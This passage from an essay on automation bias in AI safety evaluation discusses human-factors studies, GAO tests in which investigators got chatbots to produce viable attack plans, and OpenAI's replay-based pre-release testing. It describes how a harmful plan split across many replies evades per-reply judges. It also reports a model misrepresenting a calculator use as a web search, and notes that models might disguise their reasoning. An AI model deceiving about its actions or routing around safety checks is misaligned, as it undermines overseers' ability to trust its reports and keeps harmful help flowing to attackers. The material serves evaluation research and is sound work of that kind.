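One of the companies told GAO that about a third of the roughly 300 prompts received harmless answers and another third were refused, while other replies steered the user towards something less harmful. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh responds that this almost shows off the safeguards, but that investigators still got what they wanted. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found three that did not meet its current policy.

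Three in 325 is a failure rate of 0.9%, which would look low on a release form, but a person who keeps trying needs only a few useful replies. Suppose a user sends 325 messages, each with the same independent chance of getting a harmful reply. The failure rate would have to be under 0.016%, or about one in 6,300, to keep the chance of any harmful reply below 5%. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 19,000 trials without a failure to establish that. In practice the standard would have to be stricter, because a real attacker learns from each refusal.

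OpenAI's count and GAO's conclusion could also both be correct if most of the useful information came in replies that were acceptable on their own. A judge that labels each reply separately would miss a harmful plan spread over twenty replies. An evaluator who checked those labels one at a time could agree with all of them, and would have to read the whole conversation to find the plan.

In the companies' defense, GAO says that the information was not new and that the chatbots helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. A company could reasonably allow some of that information for users with innocent purposes. GAO verified the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, but Brinsa notes that GAO did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. All four companies say their products have improved since the tests.

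Over-reliance on test suites is not the most likely explanation here. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published months before the tests, had already stated that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can be defeated. Companies that know this and still release a chatbot have accepted the risk, whether because they think the benefits outweigh it or because their competitors are doing the same, so better-informed evaluators might not have changed the decision to release.

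### Why cases cannot give a rate

Only the GPT-4o episode offers good evidence that favourable results outweighed a warning. People notice when a model fails after a clean pass, but they seldom report that a model passed and caused no trouble, or that a suite found a fault and the developer fixed it. These four cases therefore can't show how often favourable results outweigh warnings or how often test suites fail.

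The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how misleading this can be. 200 of the models had a serious failure, and the suite caught 108 of them. Suppose the public learns of half the failures that reach users and one in twenty of those that a suite catches.

| | Models | Cases the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that passed | 800 | 0 |
| Unsafe models that the suite caught | 108 | 5 |
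| Unsafe models that passed | 92 | 46 |

Someone who collected the public cases would find that 46 of the 51 failures (90%) followed a clean pass, but the true share is 92 out of 200 (46%). They also could not estimate the risk of failure after a pass, which is 10% in this example, because the 800 sound models never appear in the news.

Even complete figures on the 92 models would not measure automation bias, because case histories cannot show how many of the failures the same people would have found without the suite.

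The gap between how many incidents happen and how many become public may be large. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Ten days earlier, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The six disclosed incidents and the tens of thousands under investigation are counts of different things, so their ratio means little. A new reporting process can increase the number of known incidents even if models behave no worse than before.

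These cases also over-represent developers that disclose their mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often partly because they published accounts of their own. A developer that never searched its old transcripts would have found no intrusions and had nothing to disclose. Comparing companies by their number of known incidents could therefore favour those that investigate least.

Hindsight is a particular problem for the GPT-4o case. After a failure, people find the tester who had felt uneasy, but they have no reason to record the same unease about an update that turns out well. Human warnings therefore look more reliable in published cases than they are.

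A developer could correct for much of this by keeping a simple log of each update, with the suite's results, any concerns the testers raised, the decision, and the problems users reported over the next few months. Suppose that testers were uneasy about 12 of 40 updates and that three of those 12 caused serious trouble, compared with one of the other 28. Unease would have been a false alarm three times out of four, but if the suite had passed all 40, unease would still have been the better signal. The numbers would be too small for much confidence, but the managers deciding on the next release would have a rough idea of how much weight to give a tester's vague complaint.

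## What makes evaluators look beyond the tool?

A log of past releases can show managers how seriously to take a tester's unease, but it doesn't give the tester a reason to keep searching after a clean pass. Of the ways psychologists have tried to keep people searching, the two with the best results are practice with a tool that sometimes fails and a rule that people look for themselves before they see the tool's output. Holding people accountable has had mixed results, and reminding them to double-check has done little. The participants in these studies were students, pilots and people recruited online, not safety evaluators. The remedies proposed for AI evaluation are supported more by argument than by measured effects.

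### Practice with a tool that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Software raised an alarm when something broke, identified the cause and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail. It worked perfectly throughout training for about half of them, but for the rest it gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected.

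In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with silent failures. There were only 23 students, so these percentages represent about eight people and two people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Those who had practised also called up about a third more readings while the software reported no fault.

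The difference had disappeared by the time the software missed another fault, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others also overlooked. The warned students seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Evaluators are less likely to learn this on the job, because a failure they miss may not come to light for months, if ever.

Practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had practised. At the end of the session the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but looked around no more than before when there was no alarm. Showing evaluators a few mislabelled replies may therefore teach them to reread transcripts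 without making them more likely to test the chatbot in Spanish. To learn to do that, they would need to practise on a chatbot that passes the suite but has a known fault the suite doesn't cover.

Some of the extra checking was sensible, because students who had seen two misses in ten had better reason to doubt the software than those who had seen none. If the software had never failed again, their effort would have gained them nothing. Evaluators are less likely to waste effort this way, because every test suite leaves something out.

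### Warnings, reminders and a second pair of eyes

Skitka tested four easier remedies on students in her flight simulator, some working alone and some in pairs. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to how often students missed the events or followed the wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference either, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one.

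The fourth remedy was to explain omission and commission errors to the students and tell them how to avoid both. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but were no better at noticing events the aid had missed. The explanation may have reduced only commission errors because a wrong instruction gives a forewarned person something to check, while a missed event produces no instruction.

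A warning slide in an induction course might therefore help an evaluator doubt a judge's "safe" label on a particular reply, but it would probably not prompt them to look for a failure that the suite did not flag. The wording may matter, though, because the stronger warnings in the mammography experiments did reduce over-reliance.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is an interface design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. One forcing design made people decide before they saw the suggestion and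 then let them revise their answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. Other designs showed the suggestion at once. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
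| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure, which also required the best substitute, the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

There was also a cost, which the overall scores conceal. If forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong and hardly changed total accuracy, people must have done worse when it was right. Let a be their accuracy on the three-quarters of questions where the AI was right. For suggestions shown at once,

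$$0.56 = 0.75\,a + 0.25 \times 0.08 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 0.72$$

and the same sum for the forcing designs gives 0.67. The published figures are rounded averages from a statistical model, so the five-point loss is approximate. It means that people rejected some good advice along with the bad. For a safety evaluator the exchange may still be worthwhile, because wrongly doubting a "safe" label usually costs a second look, while wrongly accepting one can put a harmful chatbot on the bank's website.

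The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The AI also always made a suggestion, so the experiment tested only commission errors. The experiments on rare cancers are more similar to a clean pass from a test suite, and in those, searching the image before seeing the software's marks did help.

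Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People who got no warning went along with it 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut that to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they did not do detectably better than people with no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to counteract a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

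The question people are asked to consider may matter more than simply making them think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they judged the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to the mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one.

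Before opening the results, an evaluator could answer a similar question about what the suite assumes about the people who will use the chatbot. For example, it assumes that they write in English and send one message at a time. This exercise is narrower than the general counterarguing that Peters tried with auditors, and it points more directly at the suite's gaps.

Holding back a suite's score until the evaluator has finished an independent search also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, cites research suggesting that people in a hurry may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the AI's advice before they decide. It also cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people moved further from wrong predictions when they had longer to think. Delaying the score therefore suits a team with a few days to spare.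 If the launch is tomorrow morning, it may not leave time to finish either the search or the review of the suite's results.

### Accountability for being right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues had earlier found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

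The pilots may have already felt accountable, since their jobs depend on it. If so, evaluators who sign release recommendations could be equally hard to influence by adding accountability. A developer also can't hold evaluators accountable for accuracy unless it later finds out what they missed. Otherwise, they are accountable for what their manager can see, which is often whether the review finished on time.

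An audience can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how concern about one's image affects AI use, participants in the treatment group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, yet the answers they gave instead were right about 25% of the time. An evaluator anxious to look independent could similarly dismiss a failure that the suite had correctly flagged.

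### Planted faults

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and telling the screeners whether they caught them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes something similar for people who work with AI. An organisation would quietly add mistakes to the AI's output, see who noticed, and offer training to those who didn't. This is a proposal, and the best reason to think it might work is the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, whose students became more watchful after the software had failed.

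The bank's manager could add five harmful replies, falsely labeled "safe", to a review of saved transcripts. Suppose an evaluator catches three of the five and also finds six real failures that the judge had passed. If real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, the catch rate is 60%, and the transcripts probably contained about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 real failures, including four the evaluator missed. This estimate is very rough, because catching three out of five is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. If the evaluator caught 30 out of 50 over ten such drills, the range would narrow to between 45% and 74%.

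Drills take up reviewing time, and someone has to remove every planted reply before the release decision. They can also cause resentment if managers use them to catch people out. Their greatest weakness here is that planting a false label on a transcript tests only whether people check the judge. To test whether they search outside the suite, a developer would have to alter the chatbot itself, for instance by training a copy to write phishing emails in Spanish, and see whether anyone discovers the change.

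### Statements of what a suite leaves out

Gaikwad proposes that everyone who releases a benchmark should declare which languages, legal jurisdictions and settings it does and does not represent. This is among the easiest remedies, and it directly addresses Tom's mistake, since he never considered that the suite might have gaps. He would have learned of them if the label "English only, single messages only" had appeared above the score.

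It is less certain that he would then have acted. The auditors who inherited their charts noticed the warning sign about as often as the others but still asked for fewer tests. A form that makes the evaluator record a decision on each exclusion might help, as it may have helped the law students checking court files. Developers can also declare only the exclusions they have thought of, so a team that has never considered how fraud works in Lagos won't list it.

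Gaikwad's second proposal is to replace the single contest with two scores. One would measure how efficiently a tester or program searches a stated list of harms, and the other how quickly people discover kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. Automation would probably do better on the first, so managers who saw only that score could cut the human testers without noticing any loss.

The second score is harder to define. Testers could inflate it by dividing one discovery into five, so somebody has to decide what counts as a new kind. A score of zero could also mean either that nothing remains or that nobody looked properly. Ecologists have a method for counting animals that would help with this. Suppose two testers search independently, one finds eight kinds of failure outside the suite, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is

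$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Together the two testers found ten failures, so about two remain. If the testers have the same background, though, they will tend to find the same failures, and the greater overlap will make the estimate too low. For example, two English speakers could find exactly the same failures and conclude that none remained.

That is one reason Gaikwad also wants permanent funding for evaluators from outside the developers' circle. The precedent is American drug testing, where the Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials from 1977 to 1993, and the data came mostly from men. The agency then issued a guideline that made including women a standing expectation. Gaikwad attributes the change to mandates and money rather than goodwill. There is some evidence that outsiders add something in AI too. UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark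 built from queries by 155 African specialists, found that English-centred benchmarks had made models look safer than they were.

### Hours for open searching and random reading

Managers can also set aside time for unscripted testing. Zhang and colleagues favour dividing the work so that experts write the prompts, software generates variations on them, and people handle the cases that depend on local knowledge. They offer no measurements, but the US government investigators got past four chatbots' safeguards by improvising, in under 12 hours each, which gives some idea of what unscripted testing can achieve.

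Managers tend to cut reserved hours first when a release is late. Testers can also spend those hours rechecking what the suite has already covered instead of searching more widely. A manager could give the hours to someone who has not yet seen the suite's score, which would combine this remedy with judging first at no extra cost.

Reading a random sample of passed transcripts has a different purpose, which is to find out whether the judge regularly misses something. In the data-analysis benchmark *LongDS-Bench*, about 10% of the answers that the automated judge had passed were wrong. At that rate, someone who reads 30 random passes, which takes half an hour at a minute each, has a 95% chance of encountering at least one error.

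The sample has to be random because evaluators who choose which transcripts to read will probably open the ones that look interesting. A clean sample is only modest reassurance. By the rule of three, an evaluator who reads 100 passed replies and finds nothing wrong could still be missing up to 60 harmful ones in a run of 2,000.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to take test prompts from real use, so that they depend less on what a developer thought to include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety tests cover too little, differ from real use and are easy for models to recognise. Their method, which is now part of OpenAI's checks before a release, starts with conversations that people had with an earlier model.

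OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on recent ChatGPT conversations. It takes these from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and strips out identifying details. It then removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders estimate how often known kinds of misbehaviour occur, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI can check its forecast by making the same measurements on live conversations, which most test suites don't allow.

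If the bank replayed last year's customer chats to its new chatbot, the test would include any long or Spanish-language conversations customers had with the old one, without anyone having to think of them.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and made those for earlier models afterwards. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. When a behaviour's rate had changed substantially, the replays predicted the new rate better than the difficult prompts OpenAI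 uses for launch decisions did.

The models also seemed unable to distinguish the replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the items in some traditional evaluations.

The unexpected behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and the company says its audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. A discovery in hindsight is weaker evidence than one that changes a launch decision, but few people would likely have written a test for this particular deception.

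Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at exactly that rate would happen 500 times daily. For one that occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a million replays include even a single case is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 9.5\%$$

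The method also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it can't follow a fraudster who changes tactics after each refusal, as the government's investigators did. Finding some kinds of misbehaviour depends on the model's written reasoning, which later models might leave incomplete or learn to disguise. People may also use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one.

A new product has no conversations to replay, and outside evaluators seldom have access to a developer's conversations. OpenAI tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from a public collection called WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data, but still low enough to be useful to an outsider.

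OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in work inside a company. A second model imitated the files and tools the agent would have used. Anthropic's one-day review fell short on long sessions of this kind, so the extension may prove more valuable than the original.

Replaying real conversations does not make evaluators more curious. A clean pass on a million real conversations is better evidence than one on 200 invented prompts, so it is also easier to over-trust. Replays would have given OpenAI a more realistic view of the update that flattered users, but someone would still have had to decide to look for flattery. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks.

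### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency. The article addresses over-reliance on a system in use, but not an evaluator's reliance on a test suite before the system is released. Skitka's experiment also only partly supports the article's emphasis on awareness, since knowing about the bias reduced just one of the two errors.

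The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. It calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, in addition to methods such as benchmarks. Automation bias would cut this kind of search short. The benefit of the testing will depend on how much time developers set aside for it, and on whether testers start before or after they hear that the model has passed everything else.

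The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, known as AI 800-2. Choosing, running and reporting benchmarks well should make their scores more trustworthy. But the bank can't learn how a model performs in Spanish from an English benchmark, even a well-run one.

### Would the hours be better spent on the suites?

A developer might reply that the effort spent on evaluators would be better spent on the test suites. People get tired, forget their training and leave for other jobs, whereas an improvement to a suite applies to every later model. Some improvements are also very cheap. Replacing the worst judges in Garak added 15 cents to the cost of a scan, so it would make sense to do that before training evaluators to doubt those judges.

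The invented example of 1,000 models, 200 of them unsafe, shows when the argument holds. Suppose a team has 40 hours. It could catch 9 more unsafe models by using that time to raise the suite's coverage from 60% to 65%, at the same 90% catch rate. Or it could catch 16 by searching by hand outside the suite, where 80 models have a failure and the team has a 20% chance of finding each failure.

For a single release, searching by hand catches more failures. But the better suite keeps catching failures without taking more hours, so its total is higher from the second release onwards and more than five times as high after ten. These numbers are based on the assumption that the hand search is useless once the release is over. If the team turns each discovery into a new test, as OpenAI did with some of the prompts from people who tested DALL-E 3, the search also helps catch failures in later releases.

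The calculation also assumes that the team knows which tests to add. Someone has to learn about a failure that the suite doesn't test for, usually by replaying real conversations or waiting for a customer to complain. A team with a list of known gaps and many releases ahead should write the tests first. A team launching a single chatbot, with no list of gaps and no plans for another chatbot, would do better to have a colleague who speaks Spanish spend the week testing it.
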